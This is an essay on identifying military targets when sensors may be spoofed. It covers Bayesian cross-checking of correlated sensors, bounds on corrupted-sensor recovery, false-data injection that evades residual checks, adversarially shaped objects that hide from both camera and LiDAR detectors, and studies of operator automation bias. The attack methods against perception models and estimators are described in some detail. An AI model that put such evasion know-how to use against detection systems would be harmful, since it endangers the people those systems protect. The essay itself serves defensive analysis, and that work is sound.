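Take the classifier from the earlier example, which flags 95 percent of hostile objects and 2 percent of the others, in an area where one object in ten is hostile. A flag from it alone meant an 84 percent chance that the object was hostile. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. By Bayes' rule,

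P(hostile | both flag) = (0.95² × 0.10) ÷ (0.95² × 0.10 + 0.02² × 0.90) = 0.09025 ÷ 0.09061 ≈ 99.6%.

Out of 100,000 objects, the two sensors would agree on 9,025 of the 10,000 hostile ones and on only 36 of the 90,000 others.

Now suppose that a single deception fools both sensors for 1 percent of the non-hostile objects. Both flag these 900 objects, and they still agree by coincidence on about 36 of the rest:

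P(hostile | both flag) = 0.09025 ÷ (0.09025 + (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02²) × 0.90) = 0.09025 ÷ 0.09961 ≈ 90.6%.

The share of agreed flags that are wrong has risen from 0.4 to 9.4 percent. Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help. Even if every sensor flagged all the hostile objects and wrongly flagged only the 900 disguised ones, the probability that an agreed flag is correct would be 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90), or about 92 percent. With real error rates, requiring a third exposed sensor to agree lowers the probability slightly, to 90.5 percent, because the third sensor misses some hostile objects and removes hardly any false flags.

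If a third sensor had the same error rates but was not reached by the deception, its agreement would raise the probability from 90.6 to 99.8 percent. Even a mediocre one, which flagged 80 percent of hostile objects and 10 percent of the others, would raise it to 98.7 percent. That is well above what any number of excellent sensors could achieve if the deception reached them all.

Two checks can fail for the same reason without any enemy action. Fog can blind two cameras at once, and in 2003 a Tornado's silent transponder affected both the Patriot computer's classification of the aircraft and the Patriot crew's own query.

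### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Control engineers have worked out when a system can recover the truth from partly false data. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, considered a system whose state, such as an aircraft's position and speed, changes by a known rule while p sensors observe it:

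x(t+1) = A·x(t)
y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, A the rule by which it changes, y the list of sensor readings and C the way the readings depend on the state. The attack, e, is zero for every uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one. They proved that no method can always recover the state if half or more of the sensors are corrupted. For almost all choices of A and C, some method works whenever fewer than half are corrupted. Such a system can therefore tolerate one corrupted sensor out of three or four, two out of five, and none out of two.

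If two sensors put a ship 10 kilometres away and two others put it at 18, the readings alone cannot show which pair is false, because either explanation requires two corrupted sensors. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which reading to discard.

The exact condition is stricter than a head count. To tolerate q corrupted sensors, any difference between two possible states must eventually show up in the readings of more than 2q sensors. Even ten honest radars therefore can't settle whether a drone over Ukraine is armed, because none of their readings depends on it. (This stretches the theorem, which concerns measured quantities rather than labels such as "armed" or "decoy", but the reasoning carries over.)

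The result assumes that the defender knows A and C exactly, that the readings contain no ordinary noise, and that the same sensors stay corrupted throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. Their best method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data. This search becomes impractical for large systems, so they also offer a faster method that works under stricter conditions. If an enemy makes three of five sensors give false readings that agree with one another, the search for the smallest set will wrongly identify the other two as corrupted.

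The bound also applies to the number of sensors affected, regardless of how many attacks it takes to affect them. A defender may reasonably doubt that an enemy could break into three of five radars, but a single decoy can put false evidence into all five without anyone tampering with them.

### False data that fits the model

Many systems look for false data by checking whether the readings fit together. The software estimates the state, calculates what each sensor should have reported, and subtracts that from what it did report. A large remainder, which engineers call the residual, raises an alarm. Suppose the estimate is x̂, so the residual is y − C·x̂. An attacker now adds C·c to the readings, which is exactly how they would change if the true state had shifted by c. A standard linear estimator then returns x̂ + c, and the new residual is

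(y + C·c) − C·(x̂ + c) = y − C·x̂.

Nothing has changed except the answer. The relay that rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals exploits the same weakness.

The attacker has to know how the readings depend on the state and control every sensor that the faked shift would affect. This is easier when fewer sensors observe the same thing. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, Melbourne's pedestrian counters, which cover 1.18 percent of the city's walkable street segments. The half-of-sensors bound gives no protection there because most of the streets have no sensor.

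Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tried adding a physical constraint to the checks on people counters. The flows into and out of a street junction should nearly balance, because people do not appear or vanish there, apart from those who use doors, stations and car parks. The researchers then let a simulated attacker who knew the whole system search for the most damaging false counts. The constraint cut the worst error in the estimated flows by 54 percent when one counter was compromised, but by only 19 percent when a third of them were. They also had to assume a past period in which no counter was compromised, and they concede that nobody can verify this.

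Military trackers use similar laws when they reject a ship's track that jumps across land. But physics restricts an object's position much more than its identity. No conservation law ties a transponder code to an airframe, so consistency checks ought to work better against false positions than against false identities.

Small or slow attacks are difficult to catch even when they don't fit the model perfectly. The detector in Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee's *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) compares each reading with a prediction from the last few. They prove that it rarely misses attacks above a certain strength, but their guarantee against false alarms covers only attackers who act intermittently. An enemy who read the proof would know to keep the attack below that strength, much as a false radar track that drifts slowly stays inside the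 tracker's gate.

### A traffic cone that camera and laser both missed

The best public experiments on fused sensors come from research on self-driving cars, which typically combine cameras with laser scanners that measure shape. Designers had assumed that nobody could deceive both at once. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it does not affect the laser scanner, and nobody had shown that aiming lasers at the scanner would also fool the camera software.

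Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, noticed that an object's shape affects what both sensors record. They started with a digital model of an ordinary traffic cone and calculated what a camera and a laser scanner would record from it. They then shifted points on its surface, by about 3 centimetres on average, in directions that lowered the confidence scores of both detection programs. The result looked like a slightly battered cone, and the 105 people they surveyed generally found it no more suspicious than the original.

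The attacks targeted detection programs from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and from the open-source system Autoware.AI. An attack counted as a success only if the camera program and the laser program both missed the object.

| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object detected | Altered object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone or bench added to recorded street scenes | camera and laser | 100 of 100 scenes | 100 of 100 |
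| Toy car added to recorded street scenes | camera and laser | 100 of 100 scenes | 91 to 97 of 100 |
| Printed 75-centimetre cube, real car and road | laser only | 84 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone at about one-seventh scale, laboratory | camera and laser | 19 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a driving simulator | camera and laser | 100 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs |

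In the simulator, the car stopped for the ordinary cone every time and hit the altered one every time. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 percent of the recorded scenes, so the attack succeeded almost entirely because of the careful design. It also kept working as the simulated car approached, with an average success rate above 95 percent at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

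This result is worse for the defender than a failed cross-check, because neither sensor's report contained the cone. The reports therefore never conflicted, and no rule for combining them could have recovered the cone.

The physical evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Cao and colleagues lost access to their test car early, so they never tested a full-size object against both sensors on a road. Their laboratory test used a phone camera and 20 positions inside a 6-centimetre square. They chose that square because the ordinary cone was easiest to detect there. The attack succeeded at 18 of the 20 positions, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent, even if the positions count as independent trials. The attackers also knew the software in full. Objects designed against one pair of programs still fooled other pairs about 75 percent of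 the time, though some pairs shared a program.

The researchers did not test radar or systems in which one neural network merges the raw data. They thought radar might make the attack harder but could not rule out that it would still work, since radar also responds to shape. Smoothing the input data reduced the attack's success rate to 66 percent, and retraining one camera program on altered benches reduced it to 69 percent. A better-informed attacker might get round either measure.

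### Attacks on fused sensors since then

According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, Li and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 to a single object that attacks camera, laser and radar together. Hallyburton and colleagues had shown in 2022 that an attacker need not attack every sensor. They sent a laser scanner false points that lay along the camera's line of sight to a real object. A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so its image seemed to confirm an object that was in the wrong place. All eight programs they tested failed under this attack.

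A more ambitious attack makes two sensors report the same nonexistent object. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted false pedestrians and cars at matching positions in recorded camera images and laser data. The software accepted 342 of 400. They call this the first quantitative evidence that false agreement between sensors can defeat fusion, but the experiment doesn't quite support that. Their own review with Islam, *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), lists PointPillars, the detection program they used, as a laser-only method. If the camera images had little influence on the result, the 342 successes mainly show that false laser data can fool a laser program. The attack was also tested only by editing recorded data. On a real road, the attacker would have to feed false data to both sensors on a moving car within about a tenth of a second of each other.

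That review covered 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors. It found that only a few examined systems that combine data from several sensors, and that real-world testing was limited. The success rates are therefore decent evidence that such attacks are possible, but they don't reliably show how often the attacks would work outside a laboratory.

A second sensor doesn't guarantee a correct result either, even when its data is genuine, and it adds less protection if the program relies mainly on the sensor under attack. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs that combine a camera with radar, simulating attacks on one sensor at a time. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image caused severe errors, though the radar data remained genuine. Attacks on the radar did much less harm,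 partly, according to Zhou and colleagues, because the programs rely heavily on the camera's denser data.

One defence is to give each source a trust score that changes with its performance. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) does this for groups of vehicles or robots that share what they see. In one test, an attacker made one member miss two objects, and the system soon marked that member as untrustworthy and kept the shared picture intact. The method assumes independence to keep the calculation manageable. If one deception reached most of the group, a score based on agreement could fall for the member that was right. The German staff made a similar mistake in 1944 when they trusted their agents over their direction finders.

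### What makes sources independent

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) considers cars that check one another's radio messages against their own sensors. The check works against false satellite signals because those don't affect laser and radar readings. It fails if the attacker can falsify both the message and the sensor reading, so the study calls for sensors with "independent attack surfaces", meaning that an attack that corrupts one should not affect the other.

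Pairing sensors that use different physics helps only if they respond to different properties of the target. A camera and a laser scanner use different physics, but both depend on shape. By contrast, the reflecting lens in a Parodiya drone strengthens its radar echo without making it look like a Shahed on camera.

Two good sensors on one ship share its satellite receiver and clock, so a false position shifts both reports. A second ship nearby may have accepted the same false signal. Reports also need to reach the person who compares them by separate routes, which allowed officers to dismiss a false warning of a missile raid in 1979.

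Shared reference data is easier to overlook. Two recognition programs trained on the same pictures, or matching echoes against the same library, may make the same mistake even on different hardware. Reports that seem separate can also share an origin. Two ship-tracking companies can sell a navy the same false AIS message from the same shore station, and one British committee approved what all of Germany's agents reported about the V-1s. The practical test is to trace each report back to whatever first observed the object and count how many separate observations there are.

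Records can show whether sensors fail together. Among 2,000 objects that later proved harmless, the two sensors in the example should both have falsely flagged the same object about once if they were independent, and about 21 times with the shared deception. But the shared errors wouldn't show up in a peacetime trial, because no enemy would have deployed the decoys that cause them.

### What cross-checking costs

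Waiting for a second source takes time. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres during one ten-second radar sweep, and the Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute in all.

A rule that requires agreement also misses more real targets. In the example, a single sensor misses 5 percent of hostile objects. Requiring two sensors to agree raises this to almost 10 percent, and requiring three to agree raises it to 14 percent. Accepting a flag raised by at least two of three independent sensors is much better, since it misses under 1 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flags about 0.1 percent of the others. However, this rule needs a third sensor, and against the shared deception an accepted flag would still be right only 91 percent of the time.

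An enemy can exploit a rule that requires two sensors to agree. Making both report the same falsehood is difficult, but an enemy can make them disagree by attacking only one. Normally, an object flagged by the first sensor but not the second has a 21 percent chance of being hostile, so holding fire is sensible. If the enemy finds a way to hide half of its aircraft from the second sensor, both sensors will flag only 45 percent of hostile aircraft instead of 90 percent. A flag from the first sensor alone will then mean a 74 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile, but a crew relying on the old test results will still assume 21 percent and let most of the hidden aircraft through.

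The crew might notice that such lone flags had tripled, from about 2,200 to 6,800 in every 100,000 objects, but a broken second sensor would cause the same increase. Either way, the crew could ignore the second sensor and act on the first, which still detects 95 percent of hostile objects. If an enemy had caused the disagreement to make the crew do this, the crew would then have no protection against a decoy meant for the first sensor.

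## How operators respond when an identification may be false

When two sensors disagree, somebody has to decide which one to believe. A crew may accept a false identification because a machine produced it, which psychologists call automation bias. A crew may also reject a correct identification because it distrusts the machine, which they call algorithm aversion or under-reliance. An enemy can gain from both errors, since false data may mislead a crew until somebody discovers the deception, and the crew may then start to reject genuine data.

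Operators have killed people by accepting a wrong identification and by rejecting a correct one, even when no one was deceiving them. In 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after accepting their computer's wrong classification of it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

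### Wrong advice about aircraft

The largest experiment on this subject, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants decided from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how they described the adviser.

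Participants changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. There were two possible answers, and the adviser was right half the time, no better than chance, so it should have disagreed with participants in about half the rounds regardless of their skill. If participants switched only when it disagreed, they adopted its answer in nearly half of those cases.

Participants had no way of knowing that, and many had good reason to defer to the AI. On average they got 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task should often defer to an adviser who seems competent. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers after 18 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

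People with a moderate background in AI switched most often, at an estimated rate of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent among those with the least background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But this measure counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so it shows who relied more on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much.

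The next experiment by Kahn and colleagues suggests that military personnel do this task differently from the public. The researchers had earlier defended using the public on the grounds that nobody had reason to expect such a difference. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

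| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets' advantage therefore doesn't seem to come only from recognising aircraft better, though five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. Their training may explain it, but the study could not test that. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

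Cadets are closer to a military crew than the general public is, but these cadets were answering a survey for a small amount of course credit. Real systems are also right far more often than this adviser was. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A crew whose system has worked well for months may therefore be easier to deceive than the cadets were.

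### Was correct advice rejected?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. But these figures probably include many people who agreed with the advice.

The study counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet whose correct first answer the AI confirmed would have been counted as rejecting the advice. The paper says the analysis was limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests it wasn't. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The study analysed 516, and limiting it to contradictions would have left about half as many. If half of the 516 trials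 carried correct advice, the 229 supposed rejections would be 89 percent of that half, and most were presumably cases where the cadet already agreed with the AI.

The evidence is therefore clearer that people accept false results than that they reject true ones. The experiment also had no stage where participants discovered that someone had deceived them, so it can't show how they would have treated genuine advice afterwards.

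A Canadian experiment comes a little closer, because it made the evidence itself unreliable. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a defence research project, describes participants deciding which soldiers to shoot in a modified video game. They shot more friendly soldiers when those soldiers might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with the enemy. When the features that marked out enemies became uncertain, participants shot fewer enemies but did not shoot more friendly soldiers.

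### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

The same project studied an identification aid for infantry. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, the lack of a reply doesn't prove that the target is hostile, so the soldier has to combine the result with what they can see.

Leaving civilians aside, a soldier who gets no reply should shoot only if

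L > [P(friend | no reply) ÷ P(enemy | no reply)] × K

The likelihood ratio L is how many times more likely the target's appearance is for an enemy than for a friend, and K is how many times worse it is to shoot a friend than to spare an enemy. Suppose friends and enemies are equally common, enemies never reply, and a quarter of friends fail to reply. A silent target then has an 80 percent chance of being an enemy, and if K is 10, L has to exceed 2.5 to justify shooting. If half of friends fail to reply, the chance falls to 67 percent and L has to exceed 5. A soldier who demands the same visual evidence in both cases relies on the aid too much in one or too little in the other.

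Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this idea in an experiment published in 2009. They used how often participants shot enemies and friends to work out how readily each person fired, and compared this with the ideal for an aid of that reliability. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Telling them the true figure led them to trust and rely on the aid appropriately. In a later experiment, participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the identification instead of showing them separately.

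This is good evidence for displaying reliability when it is known, but under attack the displayed figure may be out of date. If jamming raised the share of silent friends from a quarter to a half while the display still showed 80 percent, a soldier who followed it correctly would require only half the visual evidence needed.

General assurances about testing are a weaker guide. In the aircraft experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the public's switching rate by only 1.7 percentage points, but cadets switched nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for those still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good judgement, which it would be if the description were informative, but the well-tested adviser in the experiment was no more accurate. An enemy who spoofed a thoroughly tested system could benefit from the same trust in testing.

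### Warnings of a cyberattack

A system could also warn its operators that someone may be interfering with it. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) put 32 air force officers through eight simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. (This is not the Horowitz from the aircraft experiments.) In some missions a cyberattack affected the vehicle, and monitoring software called a sentinel could send an alert. It sometimes gave a false alert or missed an attack.

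False alerts did little harm, and the researchers rated 95.3 percent of responses to them highly desirable. Missed attacks caused more trouble. Officers became suspicious even without an alert, looked for more information and took longer to respond. The researchers rated 17.2 percent of responses to missed attacks less desirable and classed 21.9 percent as over-reliance. These percentages fit 64 responses to each kind of mission, or two per officer. The counts would then be 61 highly desirable responses to false alerts and, for missed attacks, 11 less desirable responses and 14 cases of over-reliance.

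The officers became more suspicious when an alert accompanied an attack, but not when they received an alert alone. They seem to have compared the warning with what the vehicle was doing, which suggests that a false warning need not make people reject genuine data. But an operator can also trust the sentinel too much and take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call an error of omission. The aircraft experiments could not measure this error because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

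Officers who were more suspicious made slower and worse decisions, but suspicion may not have been the cause. An attack that produces confusing evidence could both raise suspicion and make the right decision harder to find.

A vague warning can make people readier to see an enemy. In another of the Canadian experiments, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they identified more people as hostile, but they were not significantly better at recognizing those who were. They also mistook slightly more friends and civilians for hostile people. A warning that names the source under attack might avoid this, since it would give operators something specific to check.

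### Pilots who hear false terrain warnings

Some airline pilots encounter false alerts regularly, unlike the officers in the vehicle experiment, who encountered only a few. False satellite-navigation signals can make an aircraft's ground-proximity system sound a "Pull up!" warning when the aircraft is at a safe altitude. Ron Hay, president of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told CNN in 2026 that these warnings were "becoming normalized" and that pilots might lose trust in critical safety systems (Hunt, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*).

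Hay speaks for a federation representing more than 160,000 pilots, but he had not experienced spoofing or jamming himself. The US Federal Aviation Administration raised a similar concern in a 2026 guide, writing that mistrust "may ultimately impact how flightcrews utilize information and respond to alerts." Both describe something that could happen, and none of the pilots Hunt quotes describes a crew ignoring a genuine warning.

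The available counts don't show whether false terrain warnings desensitise crews. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of GPS interference in 2025, but these cover all kinds of interference, not just false terrain warnings. To measure desensitisation, investigators would need to know how many false warnings each crew had heard and how quickly it responded to the next genuine one. Asking pilots how much they trust the warnings is not enough, because trust can change without a change in behaviour. In one of the Canadian experiments, changes to the rifle-mounted aid altered how much people trusted it but generally not how much they relied on it.

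Pilots may have good reason to dismiss some of these warnings. At 11 kilometres over the sea, the altimeter alone shows that there is no mountain ahead. The danger is that a crew used to dismissing warnings will also dismiss one while descending through cloud. Suppose that on one route spoofing causes a false warning on one flight in 1,000, while a genuine warning occurs on one flight in a million. Any warning would have about a 0.1 percent chance of being genuine. Without other evidence, the crew should still climb if a crash would be more than 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, which it surely would be.

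An anonymous pilot told CNN that crews sometimes silence the terrain alarms. Doing so frees their attention while they know the signals are false, but a crew that forgot to turn the alarms back on would miss a genuine warning.

### Raw evidence and training

A crew could look at the evidence behind an identification instead of relying on reliability figures or alerts. The aircraft experiment tested this indirectly. Participants switched after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could not see one of the three identifying features. They thus relied on the AI somewhat more when they could see less for themselves, though tiredness may have contributed because the harder rounds always came last.

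Raw sensor data helps operators most when false information enters after the sensor, as when NORAD's officers compared a false report of a missile raid with the direct satellite data. It helps less against a decoy such as a wooden rocket launcher, because the original picture is misleading too. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which designs that encouraged people to verify advice independently worked best, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

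Practice with deceptive inputs is an obvious remedy to try, especially since the military normally trains operators to trust their systems, according to Gay and colleagues. But none of these experiments tested it by training one group on false data and comparing it with another. Lyell and Coiera's finding about aids of varying accuracy supports it only indirectly, since it suggests that people become more careful after seeing a system fail.

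Such training could also make people too suspicious. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 identifications are false, and training raises the share of false identifications a crew catches from 50 to 80 percent but also raises the share of true ones it rejects from 2 to 10 percent. For every 1,000 identifications, the crew would then catch three more false ones and reject about 79 more true ones. Exercises in which half the data is false could easily have this effect if trainees came to expect the same proportion in the field. A trial would therefore have to count both kinds of mistake.

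Researchers have found it hard to test target identification with real crews. Bryant planned a field test with soldiers but dropped it because exercise organisers were reluctant to change their training plans for a controlled comparison. He considered using a 2008 exercise in Florida, but the forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, were helping to run it and so supplied no data. He concluded that even a system that works as designed might not improve human decisions, and that only measuring those decisions in the field could show whether it did.

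## When belief in an identification is justified

Whether operators should believe an identification depends on their grounds for it. Experiments can show whether they do believe it, but not whether they should. A belief with good grounds may still be false. The first Russian drone operator to see a wooden HIMARS launcher in 2022 had good reason to report a real one. A belief can also be true but poorly grounded. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a soldier who decides that someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The person is a civilian, but the soldier is right only by luck, because the charity also helps fighters.

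Spoofing gives people good reasons to believe something false until they discover it, and the discovery may then take away their reasons for believing other things that are true.

### Defeaters

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the belief is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are evidence that its grounds are unreliable in the circumstances. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on an assembly line, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. This is an undercutting defeater, because the widgets may still be red but their appearance is no longer good evidence of it.

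In June 2021, harbour cameras in Odesa showed HMS Defender at its mooring while a false AIS track placed it elsewhere. The footage was a rebutting defeater, because it was evidence that the reported position was wrong. A warning about false satellite signals around Kaliningrad is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the evidence for the reported position of every ship nearby without showing where any of them is.

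Discovering spoofing usually provides an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Suppose a crew believes an aircraft is hostile because another unit said so over the network, and then learns that an enemy has been inserting messages there. The crew should fall back on the rest of its evidence, because the discovery gives it no reason to think the aircraft is friendly. Sometimes the discovery also reveals what the enemy wanted, and this can count against the identification. An enemy that forges "hostile" labels to draw fire is unlikely to put them on its own bombers.

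Philosophers also disagree about whether a defeater is a fact or something in the believer's mind. On the first view, a fact unknown to the crew can prevent their true belief from being knowledge, though they are still reasonable to hold it. On the second, a defeater is an experience or belief that the person has, and it removes the justification itself. According to R. V. Jones, the German staff had a defeater of this second kind in 1944, when their direction finders contradicted their agents' reports about the V-1s, but the staff explained the conflict away.

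An unread warning falls in between. The encyclopedia retells a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman: you correctly believe that a friend is in Italy, but unopened letters on your desk falsely place him in San Francisco. Some philosophers think that evidence this close prevents you from knowing where he is. Others think it does so only if you had a duty to look at it. The second test seems better suited to a military headquarters, which can decide in advance who has to read spoofing warnings and how fast the warnings must reach the crews.

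### One real tank among decoys

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, imagined Henry driving through the countryside and pointing out a barn to his son. The barn is real and Henry sees it clearly, but he does not know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Most people would say that Henry knows it is a barn until they hear about the façades, and would then take this back, though his evidence is the same with or without them.

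Suppose a gunner scans a field containing one real tank and nine good copies, but he doesn't know that the copies exist. He happens to look at the real one and identifies it as a tank. Does he know that it is one?

On Goldman's account, the gunner doesn't know that the object is a tank, because knowing something requires being able to tell the actual situation apart from any relevant alternative in which the belief would be false. The copies make a decoy a relevant alternative, and the gunner can't tell a decoy from a real tank. Robert Nozick's theory, which Devitt applies to targeting, leads to the same conclusion, because the gunner would still have believed the object was a tank if it had not been one.

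Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the person can explain why the process works. The difficulty is deciding which process to assess, because the definition leaves this open. Tank identifications made through this sight may be right 95 percent of the time over a whole campaign but only one time in ten in this field. A reliabilist would call the belief justified using the first figure but not the second.

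For internalists, justification depends on what is available from the gunner's own point of view. Nothing he has seen or heard suggests decoys, so he is as justified as he would be in a field without any. Internalists explain his lack of knowledge separately, by the presence of decoys he doesn't know about.

Virtue epistemologists ask whether the belief succeeded through the believer's skill. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate (it hits), adroit (it shows skill) and apt (it hits because of the skill). If a gust of wind carries a skilled archer's arrow to the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. In the gunner's case, chance decided only where he looked, and his skill led him from a real tank to the belief that it was one. By these definitions his belief seems apt, and Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. The gunner lacks reflective knowledge,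 which would also require a sound understanding of how he came to the belief and whether he could trust his sight in that field. A critic could reply that he has no skill at spotting tanks in a place where he can't tell them from copies.

Devitt's own example is closer to the gust of wind. An enemy takes over a tank's data feed and falsely reports civilians in front of a building so that the crew will hold fire. Real civilians happen to be walking past. The crew's belief that civilians are there is true, and the feed's good record justifies it, but the real civilians did not cause it.

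Whether the gunner knows he is looking at a tank doesn't seem to decide whether he may fire. A second gunner with the same view of a real tank in an otherwise empty field would know what it was, yet neither gunner has information that would justify acting differently from the other. The difference matters more to their commander. If the commander knew about the copies and didn't tell the gunner, the gunner's ignorance excuses the gunner but not the commander. The commander also has to plan the next shot, and identifying the target the same way would probably waste that shot on a copy, or kill someone if the lookalikes were occupied civilian vehicles.

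### Does the possibility of spoofing remove justification?

A sceptic could argue that no identification based on a feed is justified, because nobody can completely rule out that an enemy has spoofed the feed.

But the same reasoning would defeat almost any belief, including the belief that an object is harmless, so it does not favour holding fire. Descartes could not rule out that he was dreaming, and Bertrand Russell pointed out that nobody can prove the world is more than five minutes old. Goldman discusses one answer, that a person can know something despite "idle" alternatives they cannot exclude. He asks whether façades would matter to Henry if the only ones were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. He does not settle which alternatives count as idle, and he stays officially neutral between sceptics and their opponents.

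In war, falsification is often a real possibility. An enemy with the equipment to falsify a particular source, access to it and something to gain is a specific reason to doubt that source, as the lamps are in the factory. Each source has to be judged separately. Interference around Hormuz in 2026 gave a navigator there good reason to doubt the satellite receiver, but not a lighthouse.

Unlike whoever built Goldman's façades, an enemy can also put the copies where the observer will look. One façade in Sweden would mean little to Henry, but an army that captures one decoy learns that its opponent can build them and may bring more. A low rate of past deception is therefore less reassuring than a low rate of equipment faults.

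Goldman notes that context affects which alternatives people take seriously, and that someone fresh from a class on Descartes may worry about evil demons. Similarly, a crew just briefed on spoofing may doubt a feed that is no more exposed to it than the day before. It helps to express beliefs as degrees of confidence. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a given report is false because of spoofing, allowing for it lowers confidence in the report by at most one part in a million, which has almost no effect on the decision.

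Devitt describes a soldier who rejects good intelligence that someone is a civilian because he worries that an enemy is spoofing him. Philosophers disagree about whether such a suspicion can defeat a belief's justification if the suspicion has no basis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Plantinga thinks that even an irrational belief can act as a defeater, while William Alston thinks that only a belief with some support of its own can. Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* takes up the same dispute, in which many philosophers insist that defeaters need evidence. Michael Bergmann's position offers a way to reconcile the two views. The soldier can't reasonably trust the report while he holds the suspicion, but perhaps he should give up the suspicion. An enemy can exploit this by falsely claiming to have broken into a network. If the claim is believable, crews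 lose justification for true beliefs from a sound source.

### Restoring trust after a deception

A defeater can lose its force. The visitor to the factory can carry a widget out of the red light and see that it is still red. But the visitor has learned nothing about the other widgets, which are still under the red lamps.

Likewise, checking one aircraft by eye restores trust in the identification of that aircraft, but not in the network that reported it. Before trusting the network again, its users need to know how the false messages got in, when they started and which reports they could have affected, and somebody has to close the route. The users also have to reconsider the decisions they made in the meantime. If the German staff had learned that Britain controlled their agents, the direction-finding plots they had dismissed would have become strong evidence about where the V-1s were falling.

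A period without false reports is poor evidence that the source is reliable again, because an enemy waiting for an important attack would send none until then. If 300 randomly chosen reports from that period all prove genuine, the rate of false ones during it was probably below 1 percent, since a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. But the rate could still rise when the attack comes.

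Sometimes nobody finds the cause of a failure. NORAD could not reproduce its 1979 failure, but separate testing and the direct sensor data still justified using the system again. Operators can also restore trust in a source in stages, using it first to guide further checks and only later to support an attack.

### Devitt's proposal for autonomous weapons

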